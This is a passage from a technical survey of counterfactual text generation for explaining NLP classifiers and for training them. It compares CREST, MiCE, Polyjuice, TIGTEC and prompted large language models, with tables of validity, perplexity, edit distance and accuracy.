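Other experiments show the same effect. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) reports a test in which biographies were converted into numerical representations and back into text with no intended changes. The reconstructions had lower perplexity than the originals, apparently because the process had simplified them. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) compares film reviews rewritten by specialists with ones rewritten by the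 largest version of the language model Llama 2. The model's rewrites had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 51.1 for the specialists', but their average edit distance was 1.37, more than eight times that of the specialists' rewrites.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* reports that when large language models rewrite a text, heavier rewriting tends to go with lower perplexity, while methods that substitute individual words raise the perplexity as they replace more words. On IMDB, heavier editing went with lower perplexity for CREST and higher perplexity for MiCE.

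### The comparison on sentence pairs

On SNLI, the gap between CREST and MiCE is smaller, and MiCE has the highest validity of any generator.

| Method | Label validity | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 93.88% | 65.3 | 35.8 | 0.42 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 84.48% | 68.3 | 24.3 | 0.52 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 81.23% | 62.6 | 30.5 | 0.41 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 77.26% | 59.7 | 34.1 | 0.40 |
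| MiCE with search | 76.17% | 63.9 | 42.2 | 0.35 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.45% | 62.0 | 41.4 | 0.29 |
| Polyjuice | 41.80% | 62.6 | 39.0 | 0.40 |

The same masking percentage leads to larger edits in MiCE than in CREST, so Treviso and colleagues also compared versions with similar edit distances. At an edit distance of about 0.40, CREST with 50% masking scores 4 points higher on validity than MiCE with 30% masking. MiCE has slightly lower perplexity, at 59.7 against 62.6, although Treviso and colleagues write that CREST wins this comparison "across the board".

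They then grouped the rewrites made with 30% masking by edit distance. CREST's were more valid than MiCE's in every group with edit distances below 0.38, even though MiCE's were more valid overall. MiCE's lead thus comes from its larger edits, which are less useful as explanations.

Small edits can fail to change a sentence's meaning. In one example, the premise describes bubbles surrounding a statue in a street, and the hypothesis, "There are bubbles around the statue", follows from it. MiCE's edit was meant to produce a contradiction, but the result, "There are bubbles surround the statue", breaks the grammar and keeps the meaning. CREST's edit, "Bubbles are in the ocean", changes the meaning, but it replaces both "the statue" and "around", so it doesn't isolate a single cause.

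The crowd workers also needed large edits on this task, because a hypothesis has only about seven words and each change affects a large share of it. Their average distance of 0.42 was almost the same as CREST's at 50% masking, but their validity was over 12 points higher. On short texts, then, CREST's main weakness is its choice of replacement words, which larger masks would address only indirectly.

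### Trading closeness for validity

Treviso and colleagues trained separate maskers for budgets from 10% to 50% and tested each on IMDB. As the budget grew, validity rose and perplexity fell, but the rewrites moved further from the originals. Raising the budget from 30% to 50% added 17 points of validity and doubled the edit distance. On SNLI, the same increase added 6 points of validity and raised the distance from 0.29 to 0.41.

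SPECTRA's results with tiny budgets suggest why long reviews need such large masks. The masker learns to select enough words for the predictor to identify the opinion, and a few are enough. Training doesn't reward it for finding every other word that expresses the same opinion, and any it misses stay in the rewrite. In the negative review where MiCE left the phrase "screwed up", CREST's rewrite with 30% masking described the film as "very funny" and "worth seeing" but kept the same phrase.

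A larger budget removes more of these leftovers, but also many words unrelated to the opinion. CREST has no later step to restore those words, although T5 may happen to restore some. At an edit distance of 0.66, a reader can hardly tell which changes affected the label. The 30% setting is therefore better for explaining a prediction, despite its lower validity. Treviso and colleagues also chose it for their training experiments as a good balance between the measures.

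Training the editor further on a few of the crowd workers' rewrites, after its usual training, raised validity for small masks without making the text less fluent. But this requires some of the human labour that automatic generation was supposed to save.

### Filtering out failures

CREST can also discard rewrites that miss the intended class. The masker already has a predictor, so Treviso and colleagues ran it on every rewrite and kept only those it assigned to that class. They then measured validity with the same judge as before.

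| Dataset and masking | Validity before filtering | Validity after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 30% | 75.82% | 86.36% |
| IMDB, 50% | 93.24% | 97.36% |
| SNLI, 30% | 75.45% | 96.39% |
| SNLI, 50% | 81.23% | 96.67% |

The filter works much better on SNLI than on IMDB at 30% masking. When Treviso and colleagues applied it to their IMDB training data, about 85% of the rewrites passed. If the same share passed in this test, about 24 of every 100 rewrites were invalid before filtering and 12 of those passed, so the predictor would catch only about half of the failures on long reviews.

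Filtering suits training data, where a missing example does little harm, but it is less satisfactory for explanations because a user who asks about a particular review may get no counterfactual. The filtered figures also can't be fairly compared with the MiCE results above, because Treviso and colleagues turned off MiCE's own filter, and removing MiCE's failures would raise its validity too.

### What human raters thought

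Treviso and colleagues asked four doctoral students to rate rewrites by CREST, MiCE and the crowd workers. Two rated 50 examples from IMDB, and the other two rated 50 from SNLI. The students saw the original text and its label, but didn't know which method had produced each rewrite. They scored validity and naturalness from 1 to 5. CREST and MiCE both masked 50% of the tokens.

| Method | IMDB validity | IMDB naturalness | SNLI validity | SNLI naturalness |
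|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.60 | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| CREST | 4.06 | 3.44 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| MiCE | 2.76 | 2.29 | 4.35 | 4.71 |

On IMDB, the raters found the crowd workers' reviews clearly more natural than CREST's, whereas GPT-2 had ranked CREST's higher. The raters also found the crowd workers' reviews more valid, although the judge classifier had scored the two within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Both automatic measures therefore favored CREST's long texts more than the raters did.

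On SNLI, CREST's counterfactuals tied with the crowd workers' on validity and came within 0.01 of them on naturalness. For CREST, these scores don't support Treviso and colleagues' conclusion that people find hand-written counterfactuals more valid and natural than generated ones. The judge accepted only 81.23% of CREST's SNLI rewrites, though the raters gave them nearly full marks. The judge may be too strict, the raters may have been lenient, or the 50 examples may have been easier than average.

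Each dataset had two raters, so small differences are unreliable. The agreement scores imply that the IMDB raters differed by about one point on average on CREST's reviews. MiCE trails by more than that on IMDB, but the version rated there used a fixed 50% mask and had shortened the reviews by a third.

The published examples, which use 30% masking, include some unnatural text. In a review that praised Walter Matthau as Einstein, CREST produced "The acting is unhau" and turned a scene of physicists playing badminton into "the physic nerves of Symitton". T5 splits rare words into pieces, and the masker can select one piece and leave the rest, so the ends of "Matthau" and the reviewer's "badmitton" remained. Another review recommended a love story set against the assassination of the Israeli leader Yitzhak Rabin. CREST's version calls the film the "worst" and adds that the assassination "is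 even worse". A sentiment classifier would probably label this negative, but the complaint is no longer about the film.

The raters' instructions also favoured heavy rewriting. A text earned full marks for validity only if every phrase pointed to the new label, and nobody rated how much of the original remained. A person who reverses a positive review by changing a few decisive words can lose marks for leaving some praise in place, while a generator that replaces half the review is not penalised for doing so.

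## Training models on generated counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also serve as training data. Suppose most reviews of horror films in a training set are negative. A classifier trained on these reviews may learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative opinion. If each review also has a counterfactual that keeps "horror" but has the opposite label, the word appears equally often under both labels and no longer helps to predict them. The words that differ within a pair, such as "gripping" and "tedious", still help to predict the label. Researchers hope that a classifier trained this way will rely on those words and make fewer errors on unfamiliar texts.

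The simplest method, plain augmentation, adds the counterfactuals to the training set as ordinary labelled examples and ignores which original each one came from. Paired training keeps each counterfactual with its original and adds a term to the training objective that uses the differences between them.

### Polyjuice's rewrites as extra examples

Extra training data of any kind may improve a classifier, so a fair test needs a control. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on original texts plus Polyjuice rewrites labelled by crowd workers, and compared it with a RoBERTa model trained on the same total number of texts, all originals. The sentiment models had 4,000 originals and 2,000 extra texts. The inference models had 20,000 originals and 1,574 extra texts, and the duplicate-question models had 20,000 originals and 1,911 extra texts.

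For sentiment, Wu and colleagues chose rewrites at random, provided that at least one rewrite of each original had a different label. In a pilot study on the other two tasks, random rewrites were no more useful than ordinary data, and they suspect this was because Polyjuice lacked domain knowledge. They therefore used slicing functions, short programs that find texts with a chosen pattern, such as a preposition in an inference example. They replaced the matching words with a blank, turning "His surfboard is beneath him" into "His surfboard is [BLANK] him", and Polyjuice filled in "next to". The results for these two tasks therefore depend partly on people's knowledge of which words to change.

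The table shows accuracy on some of the test sets. The "revised" sets contain the rewrites by Kaushik's crowd workers.

| Training task | Test set | Extra originals | Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 (same source as the training data) | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.2 |
| Sentiment | SemEval tweets | 84.8 ± 0.5 | 86.4 ± 0.1 |
| Sentiment | IMDB contrast set | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.0 ± 0.3 |
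| Sentiment | Revised IMDB | 86.5 ± 0.2 | 89.7 ± 0.5 |
| Inference | SNLI (same source) | 85.7 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 0.3 |
| Inference | Revised SNLI | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
| Inference | DNC challenge set | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 0.3 |
| Duplicate questions | QQP (same source) | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 84.7 ± 1.0 |
| Duplicate questions | PAWS-QQP challenge set | 37.0 ± 0.5 | 38.7 ± 0.4 |

Accuracy barely changed on texts like the training data or on Yelp and Amazon reviews. It rose by one to three points on tweets and on several contrast and challenge sets. The largest gain, on revised IMDB, may not be entirely due to counterfactual training. Polyjuice itself was trained on film reviews revised by the same crowd workers, so the classifier may have learned those workers' habits from its rewrites. This doesn't explain the gain on tweets. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but both models did worse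 than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

For natural language inference, Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of hand-written counterfactuals. Training on Polyjuice's rewrites, which took much less human time to produce, gave higher accuracy on DNC (57.7% against 55.8%) and similar results on most other test sets.

Adding more rewrites did not always help. When they made up a large share of the sentiment training data, accuracy on Amazon book reviews fell below that of the model trained only on originals. Wu and colleagues suspect that too many rewrites reduce the variety of the data.

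### Why counterfactuals can make a classifier worse

The first evidence against counterfactual training came from hand-written data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three sets of inference examples: about 1,700 originals from Kaushik's study, the same originals with their counterfactuals (8,300 examples in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested the models on MNLI, which covers the same task but draws its texts from ten varied sources.

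Adding the counterfactuals to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but no more than adding ordinary examples. The ordinary set also had more varied wording, with 60,200 distinct four-word sequences to the counterfactual set's 42,500. A counterfactual repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example. Huang and colleagues conclude that crowdsourced counterfactuals have no obvious value as training data if they take as long to write as new examples.

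One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, the model trained with counterfactuals did worse than both other models, including the one trained on only the 1,700 originals.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Take the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from its premise. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the hypothesis now contradicts the premise. The word "two" appears under both labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the number seems irrelevant to the label. But changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction. A classifier trained on many such pairs may learn to check the verb and ignore the number.

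Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average value of yμ, with random noise. A robust feature's relationship to the label holds everywhere, while a spurious feature's holds only in the training data. The ideal counterfactual shifts every robust feature by −2yμ, which moves its average to that of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features alone. In the combined original and counterfactual data, a spurious feature has the same average under both labels, and least-squares regression gives it a weight of zero.

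However, a robust feature that the editor doesn't change also has the same average under both labels, so the regression gives it zero weight. If the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model makes larger errors than one trained without counterfactuals.

To test this on real texts, they sorted Kaushik's natural language inference rewrites into types, using categories like Polyjuice's control codes. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 rewrites of a single type, then tested it on rewrites of every type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary examples.

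| Training data | Lexical test | Insertion test | Negation test | Quantifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Lexical changes | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |

Training on each kind of rewrite improved accuracy on that kind and reduced it on the other kinds shown, as the theory predicts. The results were more mixed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on lexical changes also raised accuracy on quantifier changes from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on narrow edits therefore doesn't always cause a model to neglect other features.

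Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of change while keeping the number of examples fixed. But with more than about 2,000 training examples, ordinary data did better than counterfactuals, presumably because the workers kept making the same kinds of edit. The benefit also depended on the model. In one comparison on MNLI, BERT's accuracy was 60.2% with counterfactuals and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the normal variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with counterfactuals and 73.8% with ordinary data.

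Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the poor results on negation. Contradictions were already the largest group among the original hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". The workers were trying to remove spurious patterns, but their rewrites strengthened this one by increasing the share of contradictions.

### Replacing the human labels

If a lack of variety is the problem, a generator could supply more kinds of change than crowd workers do. Joshi and He recommend this approach and cite Polyjuice. But Polyjuice's rewrites still need labels, which limits how many a researcher can use.

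In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier to label Polyjuice's rewrites. Its input includes the original text and label as well as the rewrite, so it only has to learn whether the change reverses the label. For example, it can learn that adding "supposed to be" before a word of praise usually reverses it. People label only the rewrites the model is most uncertain about.

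Balashankar and colleagues used human labels for 10% of the counterfactuals and report that robustness, which they define as accuracy on held-out counterfactuals, improved by 18–20%. They also report 14–21% fewer errors on six datasets from other sources. Both results were comparable to those from fully hand-labelled data. The second is stronger evidence of general improvement, because the counterfactual tests used Polyjuice's rewrites, as the training did.

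*AutoCAD* needs no human labelling. Like MiCE, it masks words with high gradient scores and has T5 fill the gaps for a target label. During training, it also penalises T5 for restoring the original words when given a different label. In a test on SNLI, this penalty raised the share of rewrites with the intended label from 42% to 69%. A RoBERTa classifier then discards rewrites that don't appear to match the target label.

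Adding these rewrites to 20,000 SNLI examples raised BERT's average accuracy on out-of-domain and challenge sets from 60.4% to 68.4%. For RoBERTa-large, the average rose from 75.1% to 78.3%, about the same as with hand-written counterfactuals. Adding texts made by replacing words with synonyms, or by translating into another language and back, improved BERT's average accuracy little or not at all, so the gain from the rewrites was not due only to having more training texts.

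But there was no comparison with an equal number of new SNLI examples, the control that Huang and colleagues found hard to beat. BERT may also have gained from the filter, a large RoBERTa model, because the selection of rewrites reflected some of RoBERTa's knowledge of the task.

### Training on the pairs

With plain augmentation, the classifier has to learn which words distinguish a counterfactual from its original. Paired training can use these differences directly. *PairCFR* (2024), for example, trains on Kaushik's hand-written pairs using contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give some texts similar internal representations and others different ones.

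In the *CREST* paper, Treviso and colleagues instead use the pairs to teach a rationalizer which words to select. Their method, CREST-Rationalization, starts with the rewrites from CREST's generator and trains a new SPECTRA rationalizer on both texts in each pair. In the factual flow, the rationalizer receives the original x, selects a rationale z and predicts a label ŷ. In the counterfactual flow, the same rationalizer receives the rewrite x̃, selects a rationale z̃ and predicts a label ỹ. Training minimizes:

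L = L_f(y_f, ŷ) + α L_c(y_c, ỹ) + λ Ω(z, z̃)

L_f and L_c are the usual classification losses, which are large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Here y_f is the original's label and y_c is the label that the counterfactual should have. The weights α and λ control how much the other two terms count. The last term compares each rationale with a target mask:

Ω(z, z̃) = ‖z − z*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃*‖²

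Each part sums the squared differences between two masks over all positions. The target z* is the mask that CREST used to make the counterfactual. The target z̃* marks the tokens that the editor inserted or substituted.

Take the ten-word review from the previous section, "The acting is superb and the plot is very gripping", and suppose that CREST produces a slightly longer rewrite:

| Text | Marked words | Target mask |
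|---|---|---|
| The acting is **superb** and the plot is **very gripping** | 3 of 10 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| The acting is **wooden** and the plot is **painfully slow and dull** | 5 of 12 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

"Wooden", "painfully" and "slow" are substitutions, while "and dull" is an insertion. If the editor had written "very slow" instead, "very" would have received a 0 because it was in the original.

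Suppose the new rationalizer selects "acting", "superb" and "gripping" in the original. It added "acting" and missed "very", so the first part of Ω is 1 + 1 = 2. If it selects exactly the five marked words in the rewrite, the second part is 0 and Ω is 2.

A 30% budget would limit the rationale for the 12-word rewrite to four words. CREST therefore multiplies the budget by the ratio of marked words, 5/3, which raises it to 50%, or six words.

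Ω encourages z and z̃ to agree only indirectly, because their targets come from the same edit. It has no term comparing the two rationales, although Treviso and colleagues describe it as encouraging them to focus on the same positions. The first target is also the output of an earlier rationalizer, so if that model selected the wrong words, Ω trains the new one to repeat the mistake.

### Gains on reviews and a loss on sentence pairs

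Treviso and colleagues compared paired training with plain augmentation, using CREST's rewrites at 30% masking. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Test set | No counterfactuals | Hand-written, added | CREST, added | CREST, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| Revised IMDB | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 92.9 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 92.9 ± 0.5 |
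| Contrast IMDB | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 90.4 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 0.4 | 89.7 ± 1.1 |
| Yelp | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 0.7 |
| SNLI | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.1 |
| Hard SNLI | 73.7 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 1.1 | 75.5 ± 1.3 |
| Revised SNLI | 71.1 ± 0.8 | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |

On the IMDB contrast set, paired training raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7%, but the standard deviation ranges overlap, so the gain may be due to chance. Hand-written counterfactuals averaged 90.4%, though their range overlaps with both. The gain on revised IMDB is clearer, and paired training matched the hand-written data there, even though the same group of workers wrote both that data and the test set.

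On revised SNLI, paired training lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, well outside the standard deviations. Treviso and colleagues don't mention this drop in their discussion, where they describe augmentation and paired training as sharing the top results for inference. The rewrites themselves probably didn't cause the drop, because adding the same texts as ordinary examples gave 71.6% accuracy. Discarding invalid rewrites didn't help paired training, which then scored 66.8%.

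The agreement term Ω is a more likely cause. It trains the rationalizer to focus on the words that CREST changed, and its weight λ was 0.1 for SNLI, a hundred times the value for IMDB. CREST converts only between entailment and contradiction, while Kaushik's workers also wrote neutral examples. The rationalizer may therefore have learned to ignore words that matter for other changes, as Joshi and He's theory would predict. Treviso and colleagues chose the weights by accuracy on ordinary validation data, which would not have revealed the problem. They didn't test whether Ω was the cause.

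The number of rewrites mattered as much as the training method. On reviews from other sources, plain augmentation did best with a set of valid CREST rewrites equal to only 4% of the IMDB data. This gave 89.8% accuracy on Yelp, higher than paired training on the full set. Using all the valid rewrites, about 85% of the size of the original data, lowered accuracy to 88.0%, below that of the model trained without counterfactuals. The 4% figure was the best of several the researchers tried, so part of its advantage may be luck.

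### Whether the rationales improved

Treviso and colleagues also tested whether paired training produces better rationales. They first measured plausibility, the agreement between the rationales and the words that people had marked as evidence. The score is 1 when the model ranks every marked word above the rest. With paired training, the score rose from 0.6733 to 0.6904 on film reviews and from 0.7735 to 0.7808 on inference. They call this a large margin, but the gain on reviews is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02. A rationale can also match people's choices without being faithful.

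The second measure, forward simulability, hardly changed. It is the share of texts for which a simple linear model can recover the rationalizer's prediction from the rationale.

The third measure, counterfactual simulability, produced the clearest improvement. For each text xₙ, the classifier C selects a rationale. An editor then replaces those words to suit a different label, which gives a new text x̃ₙ. The score is the share of texts for which the prediction changes:

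counterfactual simulability = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xₙ) ≠ C(x̃ₙ)]

The simulability score is a flip rate computed with the rationale as the mask. Despite its name, it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do.

| Training | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 81.18 ± 2.79 | 70.01 ± 0.44 |
| Hand-written, added | 80.53 ± 4.17 | 69.90 ± 0.57 |
| CREST, added | 84.54 ± 1.09 | 70.76 ± 0.54 |
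| CREST, paired | 86.43 ± 1.56 | 70.69 ± 0.29 |

Treviso and colleagues take a high score to mean that the rationale contains the words that decide between labels. But the score also depends on how the classifier responds to the editor's writing. If they used CREST's own editor for this test, as their description suggests, the classifiers trained on CREST's rewrites had already learned to associate that editor's typical phrases with the intended label. Those classifiers would change their predictions more often even if their rationales were no better.

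The results fit this explanation. Adding CREST's rewrites as ordinary training examples raised the score on film reviews, even with no instruction about which words to select, while adding hand-written counterfactuals did not. Paired training added another 1.9 points, but it also trains the rationalizer to select the words the editor changed. Repeating the test with an unrelated editor, or with people filling the gaps, would show how much of the gain comes from better rationales.

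## Prompting large language models to write counterfactuals

Polyjuice, MiCE and CREST had to be trained before they could write counterfactuals, but a large language model can write them from instructions, with at most a few examples. Wang and colleagues therefore treat prompting as a separate family of methods in their survey. In the experiments below, the language model only writes the counterfactuals, and the model being explained is a separate, usually much smaller classifier.

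### What a prompt changes

Users can prompt a model to make any change they can describe, including changes that Polyjuice has no control code for. For instance, LaMDA removed references to Islam far more reliably than Polyjuice when given a short instruction and a few examples. A prompted model can also restructure a sentence or add a clause, while MiCE and CREST can only fill the gaps the masker leaves.

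Prompting gives less control over where the text changes. A prompted model generates the whole text again and may rephrase or lengthen parts that should stay the same. Instructing it to make minimal changes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that prompting early models gave promising results in most cases but weak ones on complex tasks such as relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a text are related.

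### A two-step prompt

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, regain some control by dividing the task in two:

1. The first prompt contains the text, the task and the classifier's label, and states that the label is correct. It asks the language model to list the words that caused the label.
2. The second prompt asks the same model to change as few of those words as possible, so that the label becomes a chosen alternative.

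For "The acting is superb and the plot is very gripping", the first answer might be "superb, gripping" and the second "The acting is wooden and the plot is very dull". The list serves as MiCE's mask and the second prompt as its editor. But MiCE removes the masked words and keeps the rest, while the second prompt includes the whole review and relies only on an instruction to keep the unlisted words unchanged.

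The two methods also choose words differently. MiCE uses the classifier's gradients, while the language model receives only the classifier's label, so its list is a guess based on what usually justifies that label. If a classifier labelled a review positive because of its 7/10 rating, the language model might still list "outstanding" and "superb". Running the classifier on the rewrite then shows whether those words matter, but the rating may never be tested.

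In an earlier paper, *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, the same researchers (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) first asked a large language model for the text's underlying features, then for the words associated with those features, and finally for the counterfactual.

In the 2024 study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two-step prompt with a one-step prompt for a minimally changed text. They used seven language models to explain classifiers of film reviews, sentence pairs and news articles in four topics (AG News). The classifiers were built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows results for three of the seven language models. Distance is the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text, so it isn't comparable with the word-based distances in earlier sections.

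| Model and prompt | IMDB flip rate | IMDB distance | AG News flip rate | AG News distance | SNLI flip rate | SNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two steps | 97.2% | 0.142 | 82.4% | 0.232 | 73.6% | 0.153 |
| GPT-4, one step | 99.6% | 0.226 | 84.4% | 0.278 | 78.0% | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 93.6% | 0.389 | 62.5% | 0.192 | 66.6% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o, one step | 99.6% | 0.560 | 90.1% | 0.549 | 79.4% | 0.157 |
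| Llama 3 8B, two steps | 91.0% | 0.453 | 47.5% | 0.197 | 44.9% | 0.216 |
| Llama 3 8B, one step | 97.3% | 0.522 | 75.4% | 0.505 | 61.6% | 0.466 |

With seven models and three datasets, the two-step prompt led to smaller edits in 20 of 21 cases, but the one-step prompt had the higher flip rate in 17. Naming the words first therefore restricts the edits, though not strictly. GPT-4o's distance of 0.389 on IMDB suggests that it changed much more than a short list of words.

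Flip rate and distance alone aren't enough to judge which method explains a classifier best. BAE, an adversarial attack designed to fool classifiers rather than explain them, masks words and replaces them with BERT's suggestions. On SNLI, it changed 74.4% of predictions at a distance of only 0.054, about as many as GPT-4's two-step prompt with a third of the editing. Polyjuice changed 96.9% of the IMDB predictions, but at a distance of 0.884 its texts had little in common with the original reviews.

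Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prompted models to write test examples, asking for a harder version of each text with the same correct label. DistilBERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.3% on the originals to 57.4% on GPT-3.5's versions. But nobody checked the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be cases where GPT-3.5 changed the correct answer. GPT-4o's versions of film reviews were slightly easier than the originals, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.4%.

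### TIGTEC: checking every replacement

TIGTEC, by Bhan and colleagues, comes between the trained editors and the prompts. It can use a language model without further training, as prompting does, but it consults the classifier both to choose the words and to check each replacement. It works in rounds:

1. Score each token's influence on the prediction. One version uses SHAP. The other uses the classifier's attention weights, which control how much information the classifier takes from each token.
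2. Mask each of the four highest-scoring tokens in turn, and have a BERT-type model suggest 50 replacements for each.
3. Run the classifier on all 200 resulting texts and calculate a cost for each one.
4. Keep the four cheapest texts for each masked token. Accept those with a high enough probability of the target class, and put the others in a queue.
5. If more counterfactuals are needed, start another round from the cheapest text in the queue.

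For a counterfactual c of the text x with target class y′, the cost is:

cost(c) = −[p(y′ | c) − α · d(c, x)]

Here p is the classifier's probability for the target class, and d is a distance in meaning between 0 and 1, calculated from sentence embeddings. Bhan and colleagues set α to 0.3. Their accepted counterfactuals had an average similarity of about 0.97 to the originals, which makes d about 0.016 and the penalty only 0.005. The cost therefore depends mainly on p, and the edits probably stay small because TIGTEC changes one token at a time.

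When there are two classes, TIGTEC accepts a text only if the target class has a probability of at least 0.65. This avoids the borderline results that MiCE often produces.

Bhan and colleagues tested TIGTEC on the same 1,000 short IMDB reviews they used for Polyjuice. The version that uses attention to choose which tokens to mask succeeded on 98.2% of the reviews and changed 4.2% of the tokens. MiCE succeeded on 99.6% but changed 18.0% of the tokens. In a separate analysis, masking random tokens instead of influential ones raised the share of tokens TIGTEC changed from 4.2% to 9.4%, which supports using attribution scores. Choosing tokens with SHAP worked almost as well as attention, with 4.4% changed.

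These reviews averaged 57 tokens, so TIGTEC changed only two or three in each. Those changes may sometimes have fooled the classifier without changing the opinion the review expressed. The BERT-type model has no information about the target label, so the choice among its suggestions depends on the classifier alone. No people judged the results, and Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures can't show whether readers would understand the explanations.

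A prompted large language model can usually reverse an opinion, but it has no information about which words the classifier being explained relies on. Feature-importance scores can supply that information, as in ZeroCF. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* extends prompted generation to several languages, whereas the other experiments in this section use English texts.

### Six models compared with people

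In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Mistral with human writers. The tasks were sentiment analysis on IMDB, natural language inference on SNLI and hate-speech detection.

Each prompt included a worked example, the human-written pair whose original was most similar to the new text. It showed how to list the important words, find replacements and put them into the text. The method therefore still needs some paired data, though far less than Polyjuice. A BERT-based classifier for each task was used to calculate the flip rates, and distance is again measured in tokens, not characters.

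| Writer | Sentiment flip rate | Distance | Changed hypothesis flip rate | Distance | Hate-speech flip rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 0.14 | 79.8% | 0.19 | 87.4% | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 0.16 | 41.5% | 0.19 | 54.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 0.29 | 65.9% | 0.21 | 76.5% | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.3% | 0.64 | 38.6% | 0.28 | refused | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.5% | 1.37 | 46.6% | 0.23 | refused | – |
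| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 1.06 | 44.1% | 0.46 | 67.4% | 0.69 |
| Mistral 56B | 95.5% | 0.57 | 31.6% | 0.21 | 70.3% | 0.56 |

On film reviews, four of the models changed the prediction more often than the crowd workers did, but their edits were two to ten times as large. GPT-3.5's edits were nearly as small as the workers', but they changed the prediction less often. On the other two tasks, every model changed the prediction less often than people did.

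The classifier is probably responsible for some of the failures on natural language inference. When crowd workers changed the premise instead of the hypothesis, its prediction changed in only 59.1% of cases, even though other workers had checked the labels. GPT-4's premise edits changed the prediction in 57.1% of cases.

A training experiment suggests that the models also made many mistakes of their own. Nguyen and colleagues added counterfactuals from each source to a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on ordinary SNLI examples. The crowd workers' texts raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7%, while the language models' texts lowered it to between 48.7% and 63.5%, probably because of mislabelled examples.

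The models sometimes copied one sentence of a pair instead of editing the other. To turn a contradiction into an entailment, GPT-4 replaced a premise about a photographer and a couple with the hypothesis, "The photographer is taking a photo of a dog." The new label is correct because every sentence entails itself, but the edit explains nothing about the original pair. Such copies made up at most 4.27% of any model's output.

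These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2022 and 2023 and developers have since replaced them several times. The flip rates don't show what current models can do. Even within the GPT family, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the one-step flip rate on SNLI rose from 56.4% with GPT-3.5 to 79.4% with GPT-4o. The more recent studies below use newer models but don't repeat this comparison with human writers.

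### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether a counterfactual has its intended label. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues gave human-written counterfactuals to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the right label half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The models rated from 1 to 4 how well the text fitted the label, and the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as agreement.

| Judge | Texts | Agreed with right label | Agreed with wrong label |
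|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Film reviews | 96.4% | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Changed premises | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Changed hypotheses | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | Film reviews | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 | Changed premises | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 | Changed hypotheses | 95.5% | 42.1% |

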